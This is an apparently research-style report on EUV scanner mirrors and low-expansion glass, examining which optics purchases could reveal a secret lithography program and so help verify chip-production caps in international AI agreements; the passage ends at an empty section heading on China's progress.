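# EUV mirrors and low-expansion glass as procurement tripwires for secret lithography machines

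## EUV scanners, their mirrors, and the idea of a procurement tripwire

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest layers of the most advanced computer chips. An EUV scanner, the machine that does the printing, bounces light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm) off a patterned plate called the mask and focuses a shrunken image of the pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The Dutch company ASML is the sole supplier of these machines, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. The German company ZEISS makes the mirrors, and its *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025) describes the optics as unique to ASML.

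A government that cannot buy EUV scanners may try to build them. If it hides the effort from the people who monitor an international agreement or enforce export controls, it is running a clandestine program. Such a program soon faces the problem of making the mirrors, which require a precision that very few firms have reached and a kind of glass that only a handful of companies sell. It must either learn to make everything at home or buy some of it abroad, and an outsider might notice the purchase.

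### The path of the light

Chipmakers want short wavelengths because of a simple relation, the Rayleigh criterion. The smallest feature that a projection system can print, its critical dimension (CD), is

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus) and k₁ is a factor that depends on the printing process. The best machines of the previous generation use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and reach an NA of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, which puts λ/NA at about 143 nm. The EUV scanners that chipmakers use in volume have an NA of only 0.33, yet λ/NA falls to 41 nm. In the newest "high-NA" machines, with an NA of 0.55, it is about 25 nm.

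Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, even air, as TRUMPF's *What EUV lithography is* explains (TRUMPF supplies the lasers for ASML's light source). The light therefore has to travel through a vacuum chamber, and the scanner uses mirrors instead of lenses, because glass would absorb the beam. An ordinary polished mirror reflects almost no EUV light that strikes it head-on, so the scanner's mirrors need a multilayer coating. *Optics and Multilayer Coatings for EUVL Systems* (Soufli, Bajt and colleagues, 2008) describes a stack of 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair 7 nm thick. Every boundary in the stack reflects a little light, and the layers are spaced so that these reflections reinforce one another and together return about 70 per cent of the incoming beam. Six such mirrors in a row therefore pass 0.7⁶ of the light, or roughly 12 per cent.

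In ASML's EUV source, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, a nozzle ejects tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin per second. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that radiates EUV. A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers the radiation and sends it through a point called the intermediate focus into the rest of the machine. Tin debris would damage the collector, so a flow of hydrogen and oxygen carries the debris away, which means the vacuum is never complete. The collector still wears, but ASML's sources typically run for well over a year before it needs to be swapped for a clean one.

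After the intermediate focus, the light enters the illuminator, a group of four mirrors (three in the high-NA machines) that spreads it evenly and sets the angles at which it reaches the mask. The mask is also a coated mirror, with the chip pattern on its surface. It reflects the light into the projection optics, the mirrors that form the image on the wafer. The production designs that Soufli and colleagues analyse have six of these mirrors, which shrink the pattern fourfold. They print only a narrow strip at a time, 26 by 2 millimetres in the design that Kürz presented for ZEISS in 2003. The mask and the wafer move in step so that the strip sweeps across the whole pattern, which is why the machine is called a scanner. Very little of the light reaches the wafer. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* estimates that a scanner exposing 100 wafers an hour needs more than 200 watts at the intermediate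 focus to deliver about 0.55 watts to the wafer.

The projection optics are by far the hardest of these mirrors to make. They have to keep the light waves in step all the way to the wafer, whereas the collector and illuminator only have to send light in the right direction. Soufli and colleagues report that builders of collectors and illuminators could accept looser shape tolerances and use other materials, such as silicon, in part because these mirrors sit in hotter and dirtier surroundings. An order for low-expansion glass is therefore more likely to be for projection optics or masks than for the other mirrors.

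### One mirror from blank to scanner

A projection mirror starts as a blank, a block of glass or glass-ceramic with a coefficient of thermal expansion (CTE, the fraction by which a material lengthens per kelvin of warming) close to zero. No material has zero expansion at every temperature, so if a mirror will run at about 30 °C, the maker wants the CTE to cross zero at that temperature. Soufli and colleagues warn that this may require a different material from the one in the supplier's catalogue. The CTE should also be uniform throughout the block, and internal stress should be low because cutting material away releases the stress and bends what remains.

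The optician saws and grinds the blank to its basic shape, finishes the outer edges as reference surfaces, and may etch the glass to relieve stresses left by the grinding. Polishing is the slow stage. An interferometer, which measures a surface from the interference of two light waves, maps the height errors, and software uses the map to calculate how long a small polishing tool should dwell on each spot. Each pass removes only a fraction of the errors, so the optician has to measure and polish the mirror repeatedly. In ion-beam figuring, which many makers use for the late corrections, a scanned beam of ions replaces the polishing tool.

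During these loops, tools that correct the mirror's overall shape tend to roughen its surface, and the stiff tools that smooth the surface tend to disturb the shape. The optician alternates between them, trying to lose less with each step than the previous one gained. According to ZEISS, a factory can make parts only as precisely as it can measure them. Measuring roughness requires separate instruments, including atomic force microscopes, which feel the surface with a fine tip. ZEISS tells visitors to its Oberkochen plant that if a finished mirror were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be under a tenth of a millimetre high.

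A machine then coats the mirror in a vacuum chamber, depositing the molybdenum and silicon layers one after another. It must keep their total thickness accurate to within a fraction of a per cent, as Kürz told a symposium in 2004, because an uneven coating would spoil the polished shape. A reflectometer checks how much EUV light the finished mirror reflects.

Technicians then fix the mirror to flexible metal supports inside a ring. The same ring generally holds the mirror in the interferometer during manufacture and later in the projection system, so that it keeps the shape they measured. Last, they align the mirrors with one another. They send a nearly perfect wave through the whole set, measure the distortion, and calculate which mirror to shift and by how much. The complete optical system for a high-NA machine has around 65,000 parts and takes a year to produce, according to ZEISS in Nikkei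 Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*.

### Why anyone would look for undeclared scanners

Export-control officials have an interest in such a tripwire. In 2019, US pressure stopped what would have been the first shipment of an EUV scanner to China, and the Chinese company Huawei and its partners now aim to develop their own, according to Nikkei Asia. A prototype in Shenzhen already generates EUV light but has not yet produced a working chip, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*.

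The other interest comes from people who design international agreements on artificial intelligence. Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, so most proposed agreements would control those chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, locate existing AI chips and track every new one from production onward. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals of this kind and finds that two include both caps on chip production and export controls on chip-making equipment.

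A cap on production needs a way to check it, and scanners are convenient things to count. They are huge, expensive and few. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines in a plant to put an upper bound on its output. The arithmetic is just a product:

maximum chips per year = scanners × wafers per scanner per year × chips per wafer

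An error in the number of scanners causes a proportional error in the bound. If a country has declared 20 scanners but owns 30 of equal speed, its true capacity is 50% higher than the inspectors believe.

The count of machines that ASML built ought to be reliable. Silicon Canals cites reports that the company's remote monitoring detects when a scanner goes silent, and that customers cannot move one without ASML's involvement. Even so, in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) noted in July that nobody had made supporting evidence public. ASML can at least try to account for a machine it made and sold, but its records would not include a scanner that a country built itself, so no audit of them would find one.

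Koopmanschap and Barten judge that secret chip plants cannot produce frontier AI chips today because the plants would be too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to hold for some years. Their argument is fair for buildings but applies less well to a scanner hidden in a known plant. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists undeclared chip-making machines at declared plants as one way to evade a treaty, and recommends monitoring both what the plants buy and what their suppliers sell. Monitoring purchases of mirrors and glass would extend this approach one step up the supply chain, from scanners to what is needed to build them.

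Even a complete count of EUV scanners would miss the chips that manufacturers print, at greater cost, with older machines. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that older lithography equipment can produce advanced AI chips at scale, and that China's easy access to it is the more pressing danger. A search for secret EUV scanners helps enforce a limit only on chips that depend on EUV.

### What makes a purchase a tripwire

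A procurement tripwire is a purchase that a secret program cannot avoid and that someone outside the program can notice and recognize. An item can serve as a tripwire only if the program cannot make it, few sellers offer it, and an order for it can be distinguished from ordinary trade.

Any of these can fail separately. A program that can make the item itself never places an order. If dozens of firms sell it, no one can watch them all, and a buyer refused by one firm will go to the next. If thousands of honest customers want the same thing, even an attentive seller learns nothing from one more order. An EUV scanner needs vacuum pumps, for example, but so does almost any physics laboratory. The answers also change with time, because a program may have stocked up before anyone started watching, or may learn to make an item it once had to import.

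Optics purchases fall into four kinds, and a finished mirror is the easiest to recognize. Each projection mirror has a curve that suits one position in one optical design, so an expert can tell from the drawing alone what the mirror is for. A clandestine program is therefore unlikely to send that drawing to ZEISS. It would more plausibly look for used parts or for an optics house that might accept the job without asking questions. Collector mirrors are a partial exception because scanner owners replace them in normal service, which creates a regular, lawful trade in them.

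A blank reveals less about its purpose, though its specification can reveal a good deal, because the buyer has to state the size, the temperature at which the glass should have zero expansion, and how uniform it must be. Makers of telescopes and EUV masks also buy low-expansion glass, so the name of the material on an invoice reveals little about its intended use. Blanks are useful to an observer because the program uses up one for every mirror it attempts, including those that fail.

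By contrast, the program buys a production tool, such as a polishing machine, an ion-beam figuring machine or a coating chamber, once and uses it for years on many mirrors. The only record may be a single shipment, made long before any scanner exists, and the buyer's statement of intended use. Other optics makers buy similar machines for telescopes, cameras and scientific instruments.

Measuring instruments are in some respects the hardest equipment to monitor. Atomic force microscopes are common in laboratories. Interferometers that can check an EUV mirror are rare, but a capable program might build its own, as leading optics laboratories have done. It would then order lasers, cameras and reference optics separately, and none of those orders would necessarily appear connected to lithography.

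The size of the program matters as much as the kind of purchase, because a research tool can print fine lines with little glass. The Micro-Exposure Tool that Soufli and colleagues describe used two mirrors and was designed to resolve 30 nm features over a patch of 0.6 by 0.2 millimetres. Researchers use such tools to test light-sensitive coatings and masks years before a production machine exists. A laboratory with no interest in making chips could order the same two mirrors, so an order for them is weak evidence of a chipmaking program.

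A single working scanner needs a full set of projection mirrors that can image the whole 26-millimetre strip, along with an illuminator and a collector. Three US national laboratories built a four-mirror version, the Engineering Test Stand, around 2000 and made two sets of optics for it. By 2005 ZEISS had fabricated and coated every mirror for its first trial scanner, splitting the coating work between its own plant and FOM, a Dutch research institute. A program building only one scanner can make up for a lack of industrial equipment by spending months on each mirror, scrapping most of what it makes and borrowing a coating chamber from a physics institute. It might need only a few dozen blanks and one machine of each type, and purchases that small could be mistaken for scientific ones.

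A production fleet would need many more mirrors than a single scanner. *Past, Present and Future ZEISS EUV Optics* (Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues, 2022) reports that ZEISS had delivered more than 180 optical systems with an NA of 0.33 by June 2022. Each has six projection mirrors, for a total of more than a thousand. A secret fleet one-tenth as large would need more than a hundred projection mirrors that pass every inspection, in addition to the rejects, the illuminators and a supply of replacement collectors. One polishing line and one interferometer could hardly keep up, so the program would have to buy or build several of each. Unless it had learned to make the glass domestically, it would also have to keep ordering blanks for as long as it built scanners. A program of this size would also do the most to undermine a limit on chip capacity, since one slow, hand-built scanner adds little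 to a country's output.

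## What optical theory demands of the mirrors

EUV mirrors are so hard to make because the wavelength is short. At 13.5 nm, a bump one nanometre high is a noticeable fraction of a wave, and reflection doubles its effect. Textbook optics is enough to estimate how good the mirrors must be and roughly what a clandestine program would gain by working slowly or printing coarser patterns.

### Why each pair of layers is 7 nm thick

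Light that reflects from one pair of molybdenum and silicon layers travels down and back through the pair above it. The reflections from the two pairs reinforce each other when this detour equals one wavelength, which is the Bragg condition:

2 × n × d × cos θ = λ

Here d is the thickness of a pair, n its average refractive index, and θ the angle of the light inside the stack, measured from the perpendicular. If n were 1, as in empty space, d for light arriving head-on would be half of 13.5 nm, or 6.75 nm. Molybdenum and silicon both have an index slightly below 1 at this wavelength (0.924 and 0.999), and their average of about 0.966 raises d to 7.0 nm.

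Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova (2026), in *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography*, used a numerical search to find the best thicknesses, 3.0 nm of molybdenum and 3.9 nm of silicon. This agrees with measurements of an unpatterned 40-pair mask in *The refined EUV mask model*, from which Makhotkin, Wu and colleagues (2019) fitted a total thickness of 7.03 nm per pair. With their refractive indices and the 6° tilt at which light meets a mask, the formula gives a peak at 13.5 nm.

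The number of pairs depends on how much each one reflects and absorbs. A single boundary returns a fraction (n₁ − n₂)/(n₁ + n₂) of the wave's amplitude, about 0.039, which is only 0.15% of its power. Amplitudes add, however, so a pair with two boundaries returns about 0.076 of the amplitude, and a few dozen pairs make a good mirror. Meanwhile, the light loses about 2.4% of its power each time it crosses a pair. A standard approximation combines the two effects:

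R = [κ / (s × coth(sN) + a)]², with s = √(κ² + a²)

where R is the reflectivity, N the number of pairs, κ = 0.076 the amplitude that each pair returns, a = 0.012 the amplitude that it absorbs, and coth the hyperbolic cotangent. The formula gives 33% for 10 pairs, 62% for 20 and 72% for 40. Another ten pairs add less than half a percentage point, because only about 0.2% of the light gets that deep.

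The approximation slightly underestimates reflectivity, giving 70% for 30 pairs where the full calculation by Es'kin and colleagues gives 72%. The theoretical ceiling is therefore a little under 75%, set by absorption rather than workmanship. Even the best real mirrors reflect only about 70%, because molybdenum and silicon mix where they touch, and a blurred boundary reflects less than a sharp one.

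A coating also has to be even. If every layer is 1% too thick, the peak wavelength shifts by 1%, or 0.135 nm. Each mirror reflects only a band roughly half a nanometre wide, so mirrors with different peaks would block part of one another's light. Uneven thickness also changes the mirror's shape, which is more serious. Forty pairs of layers are 280 nm thick, so a coating that is 0.1% thicker at the edge than at the centre raises the reflecting layers at the edge by 0.2 to 0.3 nm.

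### Light lost over ten reflections

In a standard scanner, the illuminator and the projection optics together have ten mirrors. If each mirror reflects a fraction R of the light, R¹⁰ gets through, not counting the loss at the mask, which adds another reflection. At 70% reflectivity, that is 2.8%. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, assumes a more cautious 65%, which lets 1.3% through.

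Because the light delivered depends on the tenth power of mirror reflectivity, small shortfalls in reflectivity cause large losses. A drop from 70% to 69% loses 13% of the light, and mirrors from a coating shop that could reach only 60% would deliver about a fifth as much light as mirrors at 70%. A more powerful source or a longer exposure can make up the difference, but neither can correct for a mirror with the wrong shape.

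### How far the shape may err

The usual starting point is the Maréchal criterion, which accepts an optical system as nearly perfect if the brightest point of its image is at least 80% as bright as it would be without errors. For small errors this ratio, the Strehl ratio, is approximately

S = exp[−(2πW/λ)²]

where W is the wavefront error, the total distortion that the mirrors add to the light wave, given as a root mean square (rms) average. By convention the limit is W = λ/14, which at 13.5 nm is 0.96 nm rms.

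All six projection mirrors share this allowance. A surface error of height σ lengthens or shortens the light's path by 2σ, since the light travels the extra distance in both directions. If the errors on different mirrors are independent, their squares add:

W² = 6 × (2σ)², so σ = W / (2√6) = 0.96 / 4.9 ≈ 0.20 nm

Each mirror may therefore deviate from its design by about 0.2 nm rms over its whole surface, roughly the size of an atom. The uneven coating described above would use up this allowance alone, although technicians can remove the smoothest part of the error by shifting the mirrors slightly during alignment.

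ZEISS's optics are considerably better than the criterion requires. Lowisch, Kürz and colleagues reported in *Optics for the NXE:3300* (2012) that the first customer optics for ASML's first scanner with an NA of 0.33 had a wavefront error of less than 0.4 nm rms. This is λ/34, or a surface error of about 0.08 nm per mirror. ZEISS (2024) reports that the wavefront has improved further in later models.

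Brightness is a poor guide to what a chipmaker needs, which explains much of the gap. Chips consist of many patterned layers that must line up, and a wavefront error moves parts of the pattern sideways by roughly W/NA, by different amounts for different shapes. If lines must land within a tenth of their own width (CD), then

W ≤ 0.1 × CD × NA = 0.1 × k₁ × λ

For 13 nm lines at an NA of 0.33, k₁ is 0.32 and the limit is 0.43 nm, or 0.09 nm per mirror. Lowisch and colleagues give the same figure error for those mirrors. The match is partly luck, since the tenth is only a rule of thumb. But the rule also matches their value of 0.14 nm per mirror for ZEISS's previous generation, which had an NA of 0.25 and printed 27 nm lines.

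### Roughness and stray light

Errors too fine to count as part of the overall shape scatter light instead of distorting the image. The fraction that a slightly rough mirror scatters is

(4πσ/λ)²

where σ is now the roughness. At 0.14 nm rms this comes to 1.7% per mirror, or about 10% over six. The wavelength enters as a square, so the same mirror would scatter 1,600 times less in green light of 540 nm. A surface with 0.5 nm of roughness, which would be superb in a camera, would scatter about a fifth of the EUV light that hits it.

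The width of the bumps determines where this light goes. Mid-spatial-frequency roughness, with bumps roughly a micrometre to a millimetre across, scatters light at small angles, so it still lands on the wafer and forms flare, a haze over areas that should stay dark. High-spatial-frequency roughness, which is finer still, scatters light out of the system and just makes the mirror dimmer.

Flare is worse than lost light, because a longer exposure can make up for lost light but brightens the haze along with the image. Lowisch and colleagues worked to a flare limit of 6%. Dividing that equally among six mirrors allows 1% each, which corresponds under the formula to a mid-frequency roughness of 0.11 nm. Doubling the roughness would quadruple the flare.

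### Heat

A mirror that reflects 70% of the light absorbs most of the rest as heat. The six projection mirrors must deliver an estimated 0.55 watts to process 100 wafers an hour, so about 4.7 watts must enter them, of which the first mirror absorbs 1.4 watts. In a vacuum, hardly any air carries this heat away. If the heat spreads over 300 square centimetres and leaves through the back of a glass blank 50 mm thick, the front will be nearly 2 kelvin (K) warmer than the back, so a change of 1 K is a realistic test.

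The blank grows by

ΔL = CTE × thickness × ΔT

A 50 mm blank of low-expansion glass with a typical CTE of 5 parts per billion per kelvin grows by 0.25 nm when warmed by 1 K. Ordinary fused silica expands about a hundred times as much, so a blank of the same size would grow by 25 nm, almost two EUV wavelengths.

Even 0.25 nm exceeds the figure allowance of a production mirror. It is tolerable because a mirror that swells evenly only shifts or refocuses the image, and the scanner can correct for that by moving the mirror. Uneven swelling is the harmful part, and it occurs when some patches heat more than others or when the CTE varies within the blank. How much of the error the scanner can correct depends on the chip pattern and the illumination, so the calculation shows the scale of the problem rather than a precise limit.

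### What a slower or coarser scanner could get away with

A program that accepts a tenth of the normal output can use either poorer coatings or a weaker source. With a full-power source, the mirrors need to reflect only 56% of the light, because 0.56¹⁰ is about a tenth of 0.70¹⁰. By the formula above, about 17 perfect pairs of layers reach that reflectivity. With normal coatings and a source at a tenth of the usual power, the mirrors absorb a tenth of the heat, so the CTE can be ten times higher. The program cannot relax both the coatings and the CTE this far, because 56% mirrors need a full-power source, and the first projection mirror then still absorbs more than half the usual heat.

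A longer exposure does not correct figure errors or flare, and it gives the mirrors, mask and wafer more time to drift. To tolerate these two errors, the program has to print coarser patterns. The table applies the same formulas to both choices, with a flare limit of 6% normally and 12% for coarser lines.

| Requirement | Normal output, 13 nm lines | A tenth of the output, 13 nm lines | Normal output, 30 nm lines |
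|---|---|---|---|
| Reflectivity of each of ten mirrors | 70% | 56%, with a full-power source | 70% |
| Figure error per projection mirror | 0.09 nm | 0.09 nm | 0.20 nm |
| Mid-frequency roughness | 0.11 nm | 0.11 nm | 0.15 nm |
| CTE of the blank, parts per billion per kelvin | 5 | 50, with a weak source | about 10 |

Printing coarser patterns can roughly double the allowed figure error, but no more, because at about 30 nm the error allowed by the placement rule reaches the Maréchal limit. If the patterns are much coarser than that, the program has little reason to build an EUV scanner, since according to Shintake the best deep-ultraviolet machines already print 40 nm lines in a single exposure. Even the relaxed allowance requires a mirror accurate to 0.2 nm, which is far beyond ordinary precision optics.

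A program that accepts 27 nm lines could also use the gentler mirror shapes of a 0.25 NA system, which are easier to polish and measure. Lowisch and colleagues note that raising the NA from 0.25 to 0.33 required larger mirrors whose departure from a sphere was about five times steeper.

Running the scanner slowly relaxes the requirements on the glass most. At a hundredth of the normal light, or about one wafer an hour, a fused silica mirror would swell by something like 0.5 nm, and a good part of that might be correctable. Silicon, another candidate, expands some 500 times as much as low-expansion glass but conducts heat about 100 times as well, so it distorts only around five times as much under the same beam. A scanner running at a fifth of normal speed could in principle tolerate that, provided someone could polish silicon to the same accuracy. A program willing to run slowly might therefore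 avoid buying low-expansion glass, but its output would be small. One wafer exposure an hour is 8,760 a year, enough for 438 finished wafers if each chip needs 20 EUV layers.

### Designs with fewer mirrors

A program could also use two projection mirrors instead of six, which would raise the Maréchal allowance from 0.20 to 0.34 nm per mirror because fewer errors add up. Scientists have built two-mirror systems for research, including the small-field Micro-Exposure Tool described in the previous section. Goldberg, Naulleau and colleagues (2004) measured its wavefront error at 0.55 nm rms, and it printed 30 nm lines that year. However, a two-mirror tool is not necessarily easy to make. For a successor, SEMATECH (2013), an American industry consortium, allowed only 0.1 nm of figure error.

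Two mirrors give the designer few surfaces to adjust, so the Micro-Exposure Tool could print only a tiny patch. Tsumoru Shintake, a professor at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), proposes to enlarge the patch by making the system longer, with two metres between mask and wafer. His two mirrors, one concave and one convex, have almost the same radius of curvature, which cancels most of the image's natural curvature. They face each other on a common axis, and the light passes through a hole in the middle of each. In his simulation, the design has a 20 mm field at an NA of 0.2, enough for 24 nm lines.

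Shintake's design uses four mirrors, two in the illuminator and two in the projector. If each reflects 65% of the light, the four together pass 18% (0.65⁴), about 13 times what ten mirrors pass. He estimates that 20 watts at the intermediate focus would expose 100 wafers an hour. The first projection mirror would absorb about a quarter as much heat as it does in a six-mirror system with the same output.

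In return, the larger mirror must be 540 mm across and the smaller one 180 mm. After subtracting the error that remains even in the perfect design, the placement rule allows each mirror to deviate by about 0.15 nm. That is looser than ZEISS's 0.09 nm, but it must hold over a very large surface. The central holes in the mirrors remove part of the light that carries the pattern. In the simulation, this has little effect on straight lines, but staggered arrays of contact holes lose contrast.

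The design also distorts the image slightly towards its edge, so a moving mask would smear the pattern. Shintake has since switched from scanning to a stepper, which exposes one square at a time with the mask and wafer at rest. The square measures 14 by 14 mm, less than a quarter of the area a standard scanner covers in one exposure. A large processor would not fit, so its designer would have to divide it into smaller chips.

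To print finer lines, Shintake's *High-NA In-Line Projector for EUV Lithography* (2025) describes a design with two such pairs in a row, in which light strikes each mirror more than once. The four mirrors produce eight reflections at an NA of 0.5, or twelve at 0.7, over a field of 18 by 18 mm. If each mirror reflects 70% of the light that strikes it, eight reflections pass 5.8% of the light, half of what today's six projection mirrors pass, and twelve pass 1.4%.

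The repeated reflections tighten the tolerances too. In the eight-reflection version, the Maréchal allowance is 0.17 nm per mirror if the light strikes a different part of the mirror each time, but 0.12 nm if it strikes the same part twice, because the error then counts double. The largest mirror is 720 mm across in this version and about 1.3 metres in the twelve-reflection one. Shintake himself calls the larger size technically infeasible, although he suggests ways to shrink it. Silicon Semiconductor's *Redesigned high NA lithography optical system aims to revolutionize semiconductor chip making* quotes his hope that machines could be built at a quarter of today's cost, which seems optimistic because nobody has yet made the optics.

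No one has shown that either design can print chips. Asia Times described a plan to test the two-mirror version with a half-scale model and then build a working system with Japanese partners in 2026. OIST's June 2026 press release, *Redesigned high-NA lithography optical system aims to revolutionize semiconductor chipmaking*, says that the simulations assume flawless mirrors with 100% reflectivity and that the next step is a physical prototype of the four-mirror design. A photograph with the release shows Shintake behind what OIST calls a prototype of his earlier design, but OIST has apparently published no printed pattern or measured wavefront from that hardware.

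In September 2026, Es'kin and colleagues at the University of Nizhny Novgorod in Russia proposed a more radical design that uses two mirrors, each with 1,128 small flat facets. A mask with a repeating pattern scatters light into separate beams at fixed angles, called diffraction orders. Each beam has its own pair of facets, which send it to the wafer at a steeper angle and so shrink the pattern fourfold. Because each beam reflects only twice, 50 to 60% of its light survives. The steepest beams correspond to an NA of 0.99. In simulation, the system resolves pairs of 6 nm lines using 11.2 nm light.

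Flat facets avoid the most difficult mirror shapes, but all 2,256 of them have to work as one mirror. Es'kin and colleagues estimate that a Strehl ratio of 0.8 allows each facet a height error of about 0.30 nm, including errors in both its position and its surface. The second mirror is 2.2 metres wide, and its facets differ in height by up to 87 cm. A support that tall with a CTE of 5 parts per billion per kelvin would grow by more than 4 nm if it warmed by 1 K. The facets also need up to 264 different coatings.

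The system exists only as a calculation. It would print only repeating patterns, and a different repeat distance may require a new arrangement of facets. A processor's layout does not repeat in this way, so a program that wanted to make AI chips would gain little from building the system.

Shintake's two-mirror stepper is the more plausible shortcut, especially for a program with a weak light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports a 15-watt Chinese prototype. If that much power reached the intermediate focus, by Shintake's figures it would expose about 7 wafers an hour in a conventional scanner and about 75 in his design. His design would also need only two projection mirrors per machine instead of six, and therefore fewer blanks. But one of the two would have to be more than half a metre wide, and the program would need a way to polish, measure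 and coat it.

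## Evidence on low-expansion glass: who can make it

To produce wafers at more than a very low rate, a program needs low-expansion glass for its projection mirrors. Two types of material are suitable, titania-doped silica and glass-ceramic. They are made in different kinds of factory, so a country may be able to make one but not the other.

### Two ways to cancel expansion

Pure silica glass expands by about 500 parts per billion per kelvin (ppb/K). Adding titania, the oxide of titanium, lowers this rate to about zero near room temperature when the glass is roughly 7% titania by weight. The American company Corning has made such glass for more than 60 years under the name ULE, mainly by flame hydrolysis. Vapours of silicon and titanium compounds react in a flame to form a fine oxide dust, which settles on a target and melts into a growing block. Some makers let the dust build up as a porous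 body and melt it in a separate step.

If 7% titania lowers the CTE by 500 ppb/K, each percentage point lowers it by about 70 ppb/K. To keep the CTE within 5 ppb/K throughout a block, a maker therefore has to keep the titania content uniform to about 0.07 percentage points. That is difficult when the block is built up from a flame over a long period.

Glass-ceramics start as an ordinary melt of lithium, aluminium and silicon oxides. The German company SCHOTT sells one called Zerodur, the Japanese company Ohara makes Clearceram, and Russia makes Sitall. The maker casts and cools the glass, then reheats it slowly so that tiny crystals grow inside. According to SCHOTT, the crystals contract on warming while the glass around them expands, and in the right proportion the two effects cancel. The reheating sets that proportion. Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2002), at an optics institute and a glassworks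 in Shanghai, heat-treated samples of such a glass and found that its properties changed sharply within a narrow band of treatment temperatures. If the outside of a large block is a few degrees hotter than the core as it passes through that band, they can end up expanding differently.

### What an EUV mirror needs beyond a low average

The zero-crossing temperature, where a blank's CTE is zero, should match the mirror's working temperature. In ULE, the CTE rises by a little under 2 ppb/K for each degree of warming. A blank whose zero crossing is 10 °C too low has a CTE of 15 to 20 ppb/K in use, whatever CTE the catalogue lists.

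Uniform CTE within a blank matters more than the average CTE because the scanner can correct for even swelling. Striae, a related fault in flame-deposited glass, are thin layers with slightly different amounts of titania. They also polish at slightly different rates, which leaves the kind of ripples that cause flare.

In the ZEISS patent *Substrates for mirrors for EUV lithography and their production*, Kaller, Clauss and Gerhard (2014) prefer a zero crossing between 28 and 33 °C. For a blank of at least 3,000 cubic centimetres, their target is a variation of less than 2 °C in the zero crossing between small regions, which in ULE corresponds to a difference in thermal expansion of 3 or 4 ppb/K. They also recommend cutting the blank so that any periodic layers lie roughly parallel to the mirror's surface. The effects of stacked layers then partly cancel, leaving a broad distortion that the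 scanner can correct more easily.

Telescope makers can usually accept more distortion than makers of EUV mirrors. *Present situation, problems and suggestions of advanced optical ultra-precision manufacturing technology* (Zhang, Hai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese 1.5-metre mirror with a figure error below a fiftieth of a wavelength of red light, or about 13 nm. That is good for astronomy, but the allowance for a production EUV mirror is some 140 times smaller. A telescope mirror's temperature also changes slowly with the night air, whereas the EUV beam heats a projection mirror unevenly.

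The best telescope glass is nevertheless close to what EUV requires. Hartmann, Jedamzik and colleagues report in *Glass ceramic ZERODUR®* (2021) that the CTE varies by less than 5 ppb/K across SCHOTT's 4-metre blanks. A company that can achieve this uniformity over four metres should be able to find a piece 30 centimetres wide that meets the ZEISS target. Poorer grades of telescope glass may not contain such a piece.

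### Which glass goes into which part

Corning's *Ultra-Low Expansion (ULE®) Glass* describes two grades. The standard grade, 7972, goes into telescope mirrors, gratings and reference blocks for machine tools. Corning tailored the other, 7973, for EUV masks and optics. The company has since added EXTREME ULE, which it promotes mainly for masks.

Zerodur was used in the first generation of EUV masks and optics, and Kaller and colleagues name both families as prime candidates for mirrors. Polishing a glass-ceramic such as Zerodur can leave a fine roughness where crystals meet glass, so the patent proposes covering the surface with a layer of another material that polishes more smoothly. This evidence doesn't prove which glass ZEISS uses in each mirror it ships today, so an observer would be unwise to watch for only one.

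A high-power scanner may also need low-expansion blanks for some illuminator mirrors, which would be an exception to the rule that such glass is unnecessary there. In the patent, Kaller and colleagues want illuminator mirrors that change length very little over a 30 °C interval, because the beam is stronger in the illuminator.

### Measured properties and repeatable supply

The table compares published figures from three makers. The first column of numbers lists limits on the average CTE of a piece, so it does not show how uniform the glass is within the piece.

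| Material | Average CTE, distance from zero | Variation within a blank | Largest size | Date of the CTE figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULE, ordinary grade (Corning) | 30 ppb/K near room temperature | typically under 15 ppb/K | about 8 m | 2000s |
| Zerodur, best grade (SCHOTT) | 7 ppb/K from 0 to 50 °C | under 5 ppb/K in 4 m blanks | 4.25 m | 2021 |
| Titania-doped silica (Feilihua, China) | 20 ppb/K from 0 to 35 °C | none given | none given | 2024 |

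Making a good sample of low-expansion glass is easier than manufacturing a good product line. *Colloidal sol/gel processing of ultra-low expansion TiO2/SiO2 glasses*, by Deng, Breval and Pantano, describes how they made clear titania-silica glass without a flame. They mixed silica powder into a titania solution, let it set for two to four days, dried it for about a week and fired it at about 1,450 to 1,500 °C. The gel shrank by about half and gave rods 50 mm long and 5 mm thick. The recipe is simple enough for a university, but the experiment does not show that a blank a hundred times as wide would survive the drying.

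SCHOTT, by contrast, published statistics on about 200 mirror blanks as early as 2006, in *TIE-37*, its technical note on Zerodur's expansion. SCHOTT's *ZERODUR®* lists standard expansion classes of 100, 50, 20, 10 and 7 ppb/K. A buyer can order one of these classes and expect the next delivery to match.

AGC, a Japanese glassmaker, has shown that it can repeatedly supply low-expansion glass in a smaller format. According to AGC's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography (EUV) Mask Blanks*, it makes its own low-expansion material and carries out every later step up to the light-sensitive coating. A mask substrate is only about 15 cm square and much thinner than a mirror, so this is strong evidence that AGC can make EUV-grade glass but weaker evidence that it could supply large mirror blanks.

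### China's progress since 2024

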